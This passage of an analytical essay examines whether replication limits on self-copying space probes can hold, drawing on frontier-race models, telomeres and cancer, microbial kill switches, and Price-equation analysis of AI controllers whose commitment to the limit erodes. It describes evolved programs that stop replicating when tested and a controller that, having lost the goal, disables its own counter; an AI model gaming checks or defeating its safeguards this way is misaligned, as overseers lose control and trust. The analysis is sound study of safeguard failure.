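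### How far could a faster lineage spread?

Chance may decide who holds one stretch of the frontier, but colonists on different stretches also compete. Hanson expects better-performing groups of cooperating colonists to hold a slowly growing share of the frontier's surface. He doesn't estimate how slowly, because his mathematical model describes a race in which selection is already complete.

Simple geometry gives a rough estimate of how quickly a faster lineage can spread sideways along the frontier. Suppose it advances at speed w′ and its neighbours at a slightly lower speed w. Its probes can travel diagonally, keeping level with the neighbours while moving sideways into the stars ahead of them at speed √(w′² − w²). With an advantage of only 3 per cent, this sideways speed is about a quarter of w.

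The frontier also gets longer as it moves outward, which makes it harder for a faster lineage to spread all the way around it. If the Galaxy is modelled as a flat disc with the probes' home at its centre, the faster lineage's share of the frontier grows with the logarithm of the distance from home. A lineage that gained its 3 per cent advantage 100 light years from home would hold almost half the frontier at 50,000 light years, while one that gained it at 10,000 light years would hold about an eighth.

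With a larger difference in speed, the faster lineage would surround the slower one sooner. In the earlier example, a lineage that launched eight probes would be 24 per cent faster than one with a cap of two. If it started 100 light years from home, it would surround the slower lineage by the time the frontier had moved about 7,000 light years out. The slower lineage would still hold the stars it had already settled, but it would have no empty ones left to expand into.

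### Patient lineages in a finite universe

If the fastest lineages claim the most space, a lineage may be able to keep its other values by acting on them later. Buhler recounts that Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that colonists who want to fill the universe with happy lives ("Eudaimonians") could expand almost as well as colonists who want only to expand ("Locusts"). The Eudaimonians would at first put as much effort into expanding as the Locusts, and would use their resources for happy lives only when further expansion would gain them little.

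Their probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these might take up only a tiny part of the memory any probe needs. If the extra weight slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Delays from dust or badly placed stars would matter far more. Shulman added that error correction would make such values much less likely to mutate than genes.

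Large differences in speed matter a great deal, but very small ones do not have enough time to matter. Even a tiny difference would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the reachable universe is finite because expansion is carrying distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes launched now could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4.1 billion at 99 per cent of it.

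Hanson's account partly supports this argument. He says that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources, at stars far behind the frontier, to colonists who stay put. Selection would act against this only weakly. Because he also thinks that settled colonies could repel invaders, these colonists would determine what the interior was like long after the frontier had passed. A lineage could therefore expand quickly and still leave behind colonies that refused to copy themselves beyond a modest number.

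Patience can help a lineage with a replication limit only if the limit does not restrict the probes racing to reach new stars. A rule such as "no more copies once every star within 50 light years has a probe" would put a frontier lineage at almost no disadvantage. A cap of two copies per probe would apply from the first star onward, so patience would not help.

### Flying direct

Hanson's frontier has time to select for speed because it advances in many short steps. Armstrong and Sandberg reject this stepwise expansion. They propose taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, then using the power to fire probes straight at every reachable galaxy. If each replicator weighed 30 grams, the launches would use at most six hours of the Sun's output. Each replicator would build a similar launch system when it arrived and fire probes at the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three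 generations would reach almost every star.

In 2008, Hanson assumed that nobody could build a seed able to travel a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage. He thought failures would be more common on longer voyages, so seeds would cover great distances fastest by stopping often. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated the danger from dust and found it surprisingly small. About one in 31 probes would survive the longest journeys at 99 per cent of the speed of light, so they allowed for 40 probes per galaxy. At the lower speeds they considered, two per galaxy would be enough.

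Hanson's condition for a stable frontier does not require short steps. If A is only 31 for a flight across the reachable universe, a colony that can launch 31 probes meets the condition G ≥ 1 in a single flight, and stopping on the way would only cause delay. The disagreement is therefore about how often probes fail. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure accounts for collisions with dust but not for machinery failing after billions of years in space. They also note that dust is much denser inside galaxies, perhaps too dense for launches at such speeds directly from the Sun, so short steps are more plausible within the Milky Way than between galaxies.

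Direct flights would leave selection very little time to act. To grow from one in a million probes to half of them in three generations, limit-breakers would have to leave about 100 times as many copies per generation as other probes. But if one of the few probes that first settled galaxies had a controller that ignored the limit, it could pass that trait on to a whole galaxy of probes without outcompeting any others.

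A strict cap on copies per probe would rule out sending probes directly to every star from a single launching site. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. That site could send a probe to each of them in one generation, but probes limited to ten copies each would need at least 12 generations. A cap on generations would suit direct flights much better. Designers worried about selection might prefer to let a few trusted controllers make billions of copies that could not replicate, although those copies could not replace themselves when they wore out.

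Groups that launch directly may still compete before they leave. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. He also finds it effective to expand slowly nearby first, then use the resources gained to expand quickly over long distances. A lineage that broke its replication limit during the first stage could therefore win the second, even if the second lasted only one generation.

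The number of probes a lineage sends may also matter more once every lineage flies at close to top speed. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and makes a probe less than 1 per cent faster, so a lineage might do better to send more probes to each target. Suppose two lineages each own half of one galaxy and divide a second galaxy of the same size in proportion to what they spend on reaching it. If each wants the largest total of what it keeps and what it wins, each does best by spending half of what it has, and they split the second galaxy equally. If a replication limit stops one of them from spending more than a tenth of what it has, the other does best by spending less than it would in an equal contest, and it still wins about 78 per cent of the second galaxy.

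Hanson suggests that slower waves of colonists could follow the first, living on stars and materials that it had no time to use. They might come from the same home, or from first-wave colonists whose preferences had changed greatly. A second wave that started from the same place at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would always cover less than half the volume that the first covered.

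## What has happened when growth limits were built into things that evolve?

Human cells, engineered microbes and self-copying computer programs have all evolved under built-in limits on their growth. Researchers can observe how these limits fail, which nobody can yet do for probes.

### The counter in human cells

Ellery modelled a counter for probes on telomeres, which limit most human cells to about 50 divisions. Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. The enzymes that copy DNA cannot copy the end of a strand, so a telomere loses 50 to 200 DNA letters at each division. By Ellery's account, telomeres start at 10,000 to 15,000 letters. When they shrink to between 4,000 and 6,000, the cell stops dividing for good or, in some tissues, destroys itself.

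The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm have to avoid this limit, or the species would die out. They make telomerase, an enzyme that adds the lost letters back. Most other cells carry the gene for it but keep it switched off, so a cell that switches it on can keep dividing after its neighbours stop. Ellery reports that 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours have active telomerase. The rest rebuild their telomeres by copying the repeats from one chromosome to another, and tumours that rely on telomerase can switch to this method under treatment.

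Tumour cells tend to have shorter telomeres than healthy cells, because they divide rapidly at first and turn on telomerase only later. Their telomeres therefore shorten as they should, and the cells that matter are the few that keep dividing past the limit. Very short telomeres also make the chromosomes unstable, so a cell close to the limit is more likely to acquire the mutations that would let it keep dividing.

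A cancer needs several other changes. A damaged cell normally repairs its DNA and, if that fails, stops dividing or destroys itself. Stopping division and self-destruction both depend partly on a gene called p53, so one mutation can weaken both. About half of human cancers have a faulty p53 gene. Despite these safeguards, cancer causes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries.

### A telomere for probes

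In Ellery's design, a row of blank memory cells leads into the probe's program, with one cell for each generation still allowed. Before copying itself, the probe physically removes a cell from its own row, then gives its offspring rows of the same reduced length. Ellery considers this more robust than changing a stored number. If every probe builds two copies per generation, a row of 13 cells limits the population to about 1.6 million (3<sup>13</sup>).

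Ellery expects the counter to be reliable if each probe builds only one copy per generation. To give two offspring identical rows, the probe needs a second counter that tracks how many it has built since it last removed a cell. If this second counter jams, the probe can keep building copies without shortening its row, so each generation can be any size, although the number of generations is still limited. Ellery's warning about cancer-like runaway refers to this fault, which resembles the failure of telomerase control in a tumour. Building one copy per generation would avoid the problem with a modest drawback, since the population would need 20 or 21 generations instead of 13 to reach the same size.

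As a last defence, Ellery proposes a computer virus that activates when a probe starts a third copy in one generation. It would overwrite the stored neural network weights, making any controller built from them useless. Setting all the weights to zero would be simpler, but tiny metal whiskers sometimes grow in electronics and might reconnect the circuits. Ellery therefore prefers weights that train the network to do nothing except output its own weights. The virus would need its own way of counting copies, because a jammed counter might never register the third one.

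A single failure could defeat the limit. Building 1.6 million probes takes about 1.6 million copies, so if one copy in a million has a counter that never runs down, there is an 80 per cent chance of at least one such copy. Its lineage wouldn't need to grow faster than the others, because they would all stop copying after the thirteenth generation. Keeping that risk to 1 per cent would require no more than about six faulty counters per billion copies.

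The counter also shares a weakness with telomeres. Human cells carry the gene for telomerase because some of them need it. Similarly, a probe's factory must be able to make memory cells because every new program is stored in them. A controller that wanted more generations could use the same machinery to give the counter a longer row of memory cells.

### Is copying a probe safer than dividing a cell?

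Wiley estimates the risk of runaway growth by comparing probe replications with the 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a human lifetime. If a replication is no more likely than a cell division to start runaway growth, the risk for the whole mission is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Wiley expects good engineering to reduce that risk by many more orders of magnitude.

Humans have a 30 per cent risk of cancer, and a hundred-thousandth of that is only about three in a million. If worn-out probes kept building replacements until there had been 10<sup>15</sup> replications, the risk would rise to about 3 per cent.

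Wiley's calculation also treats every division as equally dangerous, whereas a cancer usually needs several mutations in the same line of cells. Suppose runaway growth requires three separate changes, each with a small chance u of happening at any one replication. After g generations, the chance that a given lineage has accumulated all three is roughly (gu)<sup>3</sup>. A human cell can divide about 50 times. A line of probes that took 5,000 generations to reach the Galaxy's rim would replicate 100 times as often, so its chance would be a million times higher, which would more than cancel Wiley's factor of 100,000. With only 24 generations, the chance would be about nine times lower than for a human cell, which would strengthen Wiley's argument. Designers could also prevent changes from accumulating by checking every new program against the original, provided the checks repaired the first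 change before the second occurred.

The cancer figures also reflect protections that probes might lack. The immune system kills many abnormal cells, and a tumour nearly always dies with its host. Only eggs and sperm pass on genes, so children start with working growth controls no matter how far their parents' tumours had evolved. A lineage of probes that broke its replication limits would have no host to die with, so after ruining one star system it could move to the next and keep any advantage it had gained.

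Comparisons between species give Wiley some support. Whales and elephants have far more cells than mice, yet larger species do not seem to have higher cancer rates, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. A common explanation is that larger species evolved better defences, which suggests that safeguards can keep up with a growing number of replications. However, those defences evolved through selection among vast numbers of animals, many of which died of cancer. Probe designers would have only one Galaxy and might not get another chance after a serious failure.

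### Kill switches in microbes

Biologists often try to stop engineered microbes from spreading by adding a kill switch, which is a toxin gene with a control that turns it on when the microbe leaves its permitted surroundings. They measure success by the escape frequency, the share of cells that can still form colonies in conditions that should kill them. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a maximum of 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one cell in 100 million.

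Lamb, Rosenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies*, gave yeast a bacterial toxin gene that stays off as long as the yeast has camphor. Without camphor, an activator protein turns the gene on. In most strains with one copy of this switch, nearly every cell could already grow without camphor by the time the researchers tested them. Far fewer cells escaped in strains with two complete copies, where the median escape frequency was 8.33 × 10<sup>−6</sup> in a laboratory yeast and 3.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> in one that the Brazilian ethanol industry uses. Even the lower frequency is more than 800 times the recommended maximum.

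The single-copy strains had been growing in camphor, where the switch was supposed to be harmless, but such switches often leak. *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes* explains that a small amount of toxin harms the cell even when the switch is off, so mutants with a broken switch grow faster and take over before the safeguard is needed.

A small cost is enough. Let μ be the chance that a division breaks the switch, and s the advantage in fitness of a cell whose switch is broken. After g generations, the ratio of broken switches to working ones is about

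μ[(1 + s)<sup>g</sup> − 1] / s.

If switches break at a rate μ of one in a million per generation, and cells with broken switches have a growth advantage s of 5 per cent, those cells make up 0.3 per cent of the population after 100 generations, 26 per cent after 200 and 98 per cent after 300. If a working switch doesn't slow growth, they make up only 0.03 per cent after 300. A probe's counter should be closer to the second case, since a row of blank memory cells would hardly slow a factory down. Broken counters would then stay rare until the working ones reached their limit.

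Short tests can miss these failures. When Lamb and colleagues grew two samples of the same two-copy strain without camphor, escaped cells began to multiply after about 32 hours in one and 68 hours in the other. A one-day test would have missed them. Even the longer experiments cover few generations compared with a probe lineage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested its switches for 100 generations over ten days, according to its *“Kill switch” design strategies for genetically modified organisms*. *The eternal enemy of bioengineers* reports that another group's switches, which use the gene-cutting system CRISPR to kill bacteria, remained stable for at least four weeks.

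Escape frequencies are also hard to convert into the escape rate per replication that a probe designer would need. A culture may contain many escaped cells because switches break often, or because one broke early and its descendants multiplied. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* notes that researchers use several measures, which makes their systems hard to compare. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* provides one of the few direct estimates. In a system that combined a toxin with a need for an artificial nutrient, it found 1.4 escape mutations per 100,000 cell divisions. At that rate, 10<sup>11</sup> probe replications would produce 1.4 million escapes.

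### Microbes that depend on an artificial nutrient

Biologists can also limit growth by deleting a gene that a bacterium needs to make an essential nutrient, so that it grows only where someone supplies the nutrient. This safeguard can fail because natural nutrients turn up in many places, including the remains of other bacteria.

Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, made *E. coli* bacteria depend on biphenylalanine, an amino acid (a building block of proteins) that does not occur in nature. The team started from a strain whose genetic code had a spare "word", assigned that word to biphenylalanine, and redesigned essential enzymes to fold properly only with biphenylalanine at their core. Unlike bacteria that needed an ordinary nutrient, these could not grow on the remains of dead *E. coli*.

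The first strain with two redesigned enzymes produced no visible escapees for three days, but some colonies appeared within a week. The researchers sequenced three of them and found that mutations had disabled Lon, a protein that breaks down misfolded proteins. Neither enzyme had regained its natural design, but without Lon, enough of the misfolded enzymes survived to keep the cells alive. The researchers then altered the machinery that inserts biphenylalanine so that it would less often insert a natural amino acid by mistake, and they saw no escapes in 14 days.

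| Safeguard | Escape frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast kill switch, one copy | close to 1 in most strains | Lamb and colleagues |
| Yeast kill switch, two copies | 8.33 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | Lamb and colleagues |
| *E. coli* that needs one natural nutrient | 8.97 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Mandell and colleagues |
| *E. coli* that needs two natural nutrients | 8.79 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Mandell and colleagues |
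| *E. coli* that needs biphenylalanine, final version | none seen (detection limit 2.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>) | Mandell and colleagues |

The last result, though impressive, would not be enough for a mission to every star. Its detection limit corresponds to a test of about 450 billion cells. If none of those cells escape, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the escape rate is below about 7 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. If probes escaped at that rate per replication, the chance of at least one escape in 10<sup>11</sup> replications would be nearly 50 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, and microbiologists could find out by testing more cells, but nobody could test 450 billion probes.

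Dependence on biphenylalanine also seems to last. In *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues let such bacteria evolve while gradually reducing their supply of it. *Continuous Evolution of Engineered Synthetic Auxotrophs for Industrial Application* reports that strains descended from one of the designs showed no observable escape after 100 days and grew at normal rates. If the cells divided once an hour, that would be 2,400 generations, about half as many as in a voyage to the Galaxy's rim in short steps. These bacteria carry no toxin, so a cell well supplied with biphenylalanine has less to gain from losing the safeguard.

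Researchers have contained other microbes in a similar way without using a new amino acid. Hoffmann and Cai (2024), in *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, tagged 775 essential yeast genes, one per strain, so that the resulting protein breaks down unless the hormone estradiol is present. The best strain grew normally with estradiol. After a further change, its escape frequency without estradiol was below 10<sup>−8</sup>.

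For a probe, the equivalent would be a part that its factory could not make, such as an advanced computer chip. If the first probe launched with a million of these chips and every working probe needed one, the population could never exceed a million, however the probes divided the stock. This would cap the whole population without a counter or messages between stars. But the probes could not replace chips that wore out, so the population would eventually shrink.

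Mandell and colleagues also found that bacteria that escaped from the early two-enzyme strain grew slowly. They took almost six hours or more to double, compared with about one hour for the contained strain when it had biphenylalanine. When the researchers mixed the escapees with bacteria that did not depend on biphenylalanine, the escapees started with a hundredfold advantage in numbers but lost their lead within eight hours. A damaged probe that broke its replication limit might be just as slow, but the bacteria that overtook the escapees had no limit on their growth. Probes that kept to their limit and had already reached it could not crowd out others in this way unless they held all the available territory.

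### Why several safeguards can be better than one

If two safeguards fail independently, each in one cell in a million, both should fail in only one cell in a trillion. In the experiments, however, safeguards often failed together, so combining them gave less protection than this.

Lamb and colleagues built a yeast strain with two toxin genes but only one gene for the activator that turns them on. It escaped containment completely, presumably because one broken activator would leave both toxins off. Doubling the whole system helped far more, but the copies could still fail together. In a commentary on the study, *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, Bisson (2025) notes that several escapees seemed to have acquired a mutation in one copy and then duplicated the mutation. Yeast can repair one copy of a gene using the other as a template, and this sometimes replaces a working copy with a broken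 one. A probe that repaired its programs from a damaged backup would have the same problem.

Lamb and colleagues sequenced seven yeast escapees and found that three still had an intact switch but had acquired mutations elsewhere in their genomes. Similarly, the loss of Lon in *E. coli* let cells survive with two misfolded enzymes at once. Protecting the safeguard itself, for example with an error-correcting code, does not prevent this kind of escape.

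Safeguards work better together when no single change gets around both of them. Mandell and colleagues found that without biphenylalanine, some redesigned enzymes worked best with the natural amino acid leucine and others with tryptophan. Escapees grew faster when both enzymes in a pair tolerated leucine than when the two worked best with different amino acids. By contrast, making *E. coli* depend on a second natural nutrient had almost no effect on its escape frequency.

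How much each safeguard slows growth also matters. Suppose a microbe carries two kill switches and both leak. Cells that lose one switch grow faster, and soon billions of cells have only one left to lose. Both switches can then fail one after the other, without the one-in-a-trillion chance of failing together. This may be why Lamb and colleagues gained nothing by adding further copies of the activator gene. Mutations had built up in the switches before the test began.

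Designers have responded by combining different kinds of protection. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* describes bacteria with duplicated switch components and a weakened response to DNA damage, because that response can raise the mutation rate. The researchers also added a closely related strain to compete with any escapees. In *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*, yeast that needed an artificial amino acid at two stages of making essential proteins showed no escapes in 14 days, with a detection limit of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. Bisson still thinks a zero escape rate may be impossible to achieve or guarantee.

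### Programs that passed the test

Researchers call self-copying programs like those in Tierra "digital organisms". Tierra had no rule against copying too fast, so the faster programs that evolved there show only what selection does without a limit. Avida, a later system, can reward programs for solving logic problems by making their descendants replicate faster. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) used populations of 3,600 Avida programs. When the researchers turned the rewards off, selection improved only the copying process.

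*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt by the computer scientist Charles Ofria to keep digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, without the complication of mutations that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but then rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs.

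Randomising the inputs helped but did not solve the problem. Some organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their replication, but only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

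Ofria's screening removed the fast replicators it could detect and left the ones it couldn't, so selection favoured whatever made them hard to detect, even though none of these programs was aware of being tested. A parent probe that tested each new controller in a simulation, and scrapped any that exceeded the limit, could produce the same result over many generations. Ofria eventually solved the problem by watching every organism and deleting offenders at once, which would be difficult to do with probes because the nearest one to an offender might be ten light years away.

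A limit can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. To prevent runaway computation, its users capped the processor time each program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using no processor time and so never reaching the cap. Similarly, a cap on "probes" might not restrain a lineage that built stationary factories.

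### Replicators with no view about their limits

None of these replicators valued its limit, and a yeast cell with a broken kill switch benefits if the switch stays broken. A controller that did value its replication limit could notice a jammed counter, replace it, and scrap any probes it had built while the counter was jammed. But a controller that no longer valued its limit could study a missing part and work out how to make it, whereas bacteria without biphenylalanine could escape only through a lucky mutation.

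## Does putting the limit in the controller's goals prevent takeover or delay it?

A controller that wants more copies than its counter allows may have centuries at one star to look for a way around the counter, but one that values the replication limit has no reason to look. It also has a reason to check its successors, since any that ignored the limit would build the surplus probes it had declined to build. Before launching a new probe, it could test how much weight the new controller gives the limit, then correct or scrap the controller if it gives too little.

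Without such checks, a limit that depends on goals tends to undermine itself. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin made this argument about appeals to people's consciences to have fewer children. People who ignore the appeal have more children than people who heed it, and if children take after their parents, the gap widens in every generation. In an essay in the journal *Zygon*, Hardin imagined being God and creating an altruistic species. He argued that even God could not make the altruism persist, because random mutations are inevitable.

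A controller might be able to measure how strongly the controllers it builds value the limit and strengthen that value before they leave, which human parents cannot do with a child's conscience. But it will do so only while it values the limit itself. A controller that has lost this goal no longer checks for it in the controllers it builds, so its descendants inherit the altered goal and don't check for it either.

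### Separating selection from transmission

Goal checking doesn't stop limit-breakers from leaving more copies. It changes what their offspring are like. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates these two effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it essentially as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The letter z stands for any numerical trait. Here it can be a controller's deviation, which is how many points less weight it gives the limit than the first controller did. If the first controller gave the limit a weight of 100 and a later one gives it 90, the later one has a z of 10. The bar means an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average deviation from one generation of probes to the next.

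Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a probe leaves divided by the average number. The selection term is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if controllers with larger deviations leave more copies and zero if the deviation doesn't affect copying.

Δz is the offspring's deviation minus the parent's. The transmission term, E(wΔz), averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to those that leave more copies. It includes every change between parent and offspring, whether caused by damage, learning or deliberate correction.

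Suppose half the controllers have a deviation of 0 and leave two copies each, while the other half have a deviation of 10 and leave three. The average number of copies is 2.5, so the relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. The average deviation among the parents is 5, and the selection term is

(½ × 0.8 × 0) + (½ × 1.2 × 10) − 5 = 1.

With perfect copying, the average deviation in the next generation would be 6. If each parent instead compares its offspring with a stored copy of the original controller and removes half of any deviation, the transmission term is ½ × 1.2 × (−5), or −3, and the average falls from 5 to 3. Selection favours the larger deviation as strongly as before and still adds 1 to the average, but checking subtracts 3.

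*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) describes a simulation of a similar contest. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learned their songs from singers in the generation before. Those with the most complicated songs attracted the most learners, so selection favoured complexity. But the learners forgot some of the complications and replaced them with something more predictable, and the songs became steadily simpler.

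Nettle explains that biologists can usually ignore the transmission term because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. But a controller that values the limit would care about the goals it passes on, just as people care about the songs they learn. Transmission could also reinforce selection against the limit if experience tended to make controllers value the limit less and they passed that change on.

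Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and yields no predictions by itself, so any forecast needs further assumptions about how selection and checking work. The equation can also be applied to nonliving things. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends it to cases where one individual is only partly the offspring of another. This version would suit a probe that got its factory from one parent and its habits from another probe's log.

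### Checking against a fixed original

Suppose selection raises the average deviation by S points in every generation, and checking then removes a fraction c of the total deviation from the original. If the average starts at z̄, the next generation's average is

(1 − c)(z̄ + S).

The deviation stops growing when this equals z̄, which happens at

z̄ = S(1 − c)/c.

If S is 1 and c is 0.1, each generation of controllers corrects a tenth of the deviation. The average deviation is 0.9 points after one generation, 5.9 after ten and 8.3 after 24, and it settles at 9. It settles because checking removes more when the deviation is larger, while selection adds the same amount each generation. If checking removed half the deviation, the average would settle at 1 point. If it removed only a hundredth, the average would settle at 99, and controllers that had started by weighing the limit at 100 would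 barely value it.

A deviation of 9 points may be harmless. If an extra copy were never worth more than 50 points to a controller, one that weighed the limit at 91 would still obey it. Designers could therefore start with a weight far above any benefit they foresaw. S would be zero as long as every controller's weight stayed above the benefit of an extra copy, so selection could begin only after some controller's weight had drifted most of the way down for other reasons.

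The comparison requires an original that doesn't change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution with complicated goals might keep one central authority on what they mean, and check that every other system intends to follow it. This is simpler to check than agreement with a whole set of values. Having a single authority also avoids conflict between separate interpreters whose readings gradually diverge. But a probe 1,000 light years from the authority would wait 2,000 years for an answer, so it would have to carry its own copy of the original. Error-correcting codes could keep that copy intact for as long as the controller kept consulting it.

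### Checking only against the parent

A controller might instead use itself as the standard. This would be easier than consulting an archive, and a controller that had spent a thousand years working out what the limit meant might trust its own understanding more than that of a newly started copy of the original.

Freitas and Merkle report a classification by a correspondent, Luksha, that measures a copy's fidelity both to the original replicator and to its parent. The two measures can give very different results, because if each copy can differ from its parent by at most D, the copy in generation t can differ from the original by as much as t × D.

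Suppose each controller rejects any successor that gives the limit a weight more than 1 per cent different from its own. If each generation gives the limit 0.9 per cent less weight than the one before, every successor passes. The limit loses half its original weight in 77 generations and about 99 per cent of it in 500. A check against the original controller with the same tolerance would reject the second generation, which would already give the limit 1.8 per cent less weight than the original did.

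In the Price equation, a perfect comparison with the parent makes the transmission term zero but doesn't change the selection term. If selection adds 1 point per generation, the deviation reaches 9 points after nine generations and keeps growing. After 100 generations, the average controller gives the limit no weight. Correction against the original, with a c of only 0.1, would have held the deviation at 9 points indefinitely.

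Comparing each successor with its parent also lets controllers drift apart even without selection. If each successor differs randomly from its parent with a standard deviation of half a point, the population's standard deviation reaches about 35 points after 5,000 generations. The average is unchanged, but selection has far more variation to act on than it did at launch.

Having parents judge their offspring also reverses the approach in *AGI and Lock-in*, where less experienced systems check more experienced ones. It might be safer to have a freshly started copy of the original judge the offspring, and also judge the parent before the parent can build anything. But the parent runs the factory, so this would work only if the parent accepted the verdict.

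### Lineages that check less

We have assumed so far that every lineage checks its successors equally well. If most lineages remove a tenth of the deviation in each generation, a few remove only a twentieth, and S is 1 in both groups, the deviation settles at 9 points in the first group and 19 in the second.

How much this difference matters depends on how strongly the deviation affects copying. According to Gardner, the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait. An S of 1 could therefore mean that each point of deviation raises fitness by 1 per cent and that the standard deviation among controllers is 10 points (a variance of 100). The careless lineages, with 10 more points of deviation, would then leave about 10 per cent more copies per generation. Starting from one probe in a million, they would make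 up half the population after about 145 generations. Lineages that removed only a fortieth of the deviation would settle at 39 points and could replace them in turn.

The real gap would probably be wider, because careless checking also leaves more variation for selection to act on. Careless checking spreads only because it results in controllers that copy more.

A controller that wanted the limit to last would also test whether its successors checked their own successors. This would slow the erosion of checking, just as checking slows the erosion of the goal. But a controller that didn't care whether its successors checked would not correct them, so this extra test would be open to the same erosion.

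Checking also uses resources. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the "safety tax", which is whatever developers must give up to make an AI system safe, often some of its performance. The higher the tax, the more reason there is to skip the safety measures. A lineage of probes that skipped checking would gain only if it could use the saved resources to make more copies or make them faster. If every lineage already has enough resources to make the ten copies its limit allows, a lineage that skips the checks but still obeys the limit can't make an eleventh. The limit therefore reduces the incentive to skip the checks that preserve it.

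This protection is weaker at the frontier, where speed matters more than numbers. In the earlier example of a race between lineages, the fastest took 291 years per generation. Ten years of checking at each star would slow it by about 3 per cent, and it could eventually lose almost half the frontier if a rival skipped the checks early enough.

A lineage may also stop checking long before it breaks the limit. Suppose each replication has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a controller that no longer checks its successors. In lineages that don't check, suppose each replication also has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one that breaks the limit. If both changes had to happen in the same replication, a mission of 10<sup>11</sup> replications would have only 0.1 expected escapes. But they can happen generations apart. If the average probe has 1,000 generations of ancestors, about one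 probe in 1,000 will belong to a lineage that has already stopped checking, and the expected number of escapes is

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 100.

Until the second change happened, such a lineage would build exactly as many probes as it should. Counting its copies would reveal nothing wrong.

### When a delay is long enough

If checking against the original never weakened in any lineage, the deviation would stay bounded forever. With a large enough safety margin, putting the limit in the controller's goals would then prevent a takeover rather than delay it. If checking can fail, the outcome depends on how often it fails and how long the probes keep copying themselves.

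A hundred billion probes that each build one replacement every 1,000 years would make 100 million replications a year. If one new controller in a billion would break the limit without checks, there would be an escape about every ten years. The table shows the effect of checks that miss different proportions of these controllers.

| Dangerous controllers that checks miss | Average wait for an escape | Expected escapes in a billion years | Chance of at least one |
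|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 million years | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion years | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion years | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Checks that miss one dangerous controller in a million make escapes a million times rarer, but over a billion years they only delay the first escape. Over a 10,000-year mission, the same checks would leave 0.001 expected escapes, which designers could reasonably call prevention. A delay amounts to prevention when the expected number of escapes over the whole period is well below one. Designers can achieve this by improving the checks or ending replication sooner.

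Some escaped lineages would die out by chance. With a 1 per cent advantage in a steady population, about two in 100 would survive, which is still enough for a takeover unless something stops them.

These figures also assume that the checks stay as good as they were at launch. If lineages that check less are spreading, a million years without an escape is weak evidence that the next million will pass without one.

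### Combining goals with external limits

Designers could use both kinds of enforcement. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always fail together.

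Suppose a probe's counter fails in one replication in a million, and its controller loses the goal in one in ten million. If these failures are independent, both happen in one replication in ten trillion (10<sup>−13</sup>), which keeps the risk at about 1 per cent over 10<sup>11</sup> replications.

Loss of the goal and failure of the counter are unlikely to be independent, because a controller can act on its counter. A controller that still values the limit can repair a jammed counter, but one that has lost the goal has a reason to disable its counter, and it runs the factory that builds the counters for its offspring. Even if such a controller succeeded only one time in ten, the combined failure rate would be at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, which means about 1,000 expected escapes instead of 0.01.

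A controller's goals are a good backup for a counter, but the reverse is true only if the controller can't defeat the counter. A part that the factory can't make would be a better backup, at least until the controller learned to make it. Designers might also keep the counter's design out of the controller's memory, but then the controller couldn't repair the counter.

A single fault could also damage both safeguards. For example, a badly calibrated instrument might let both defective counters and defective controllers pass inspection. Similarly, nuclear power plants have redundant safety systems, and much of the remaining risk comes from causes that disable several of them at once, such as a design flaw or faulty maintenance.

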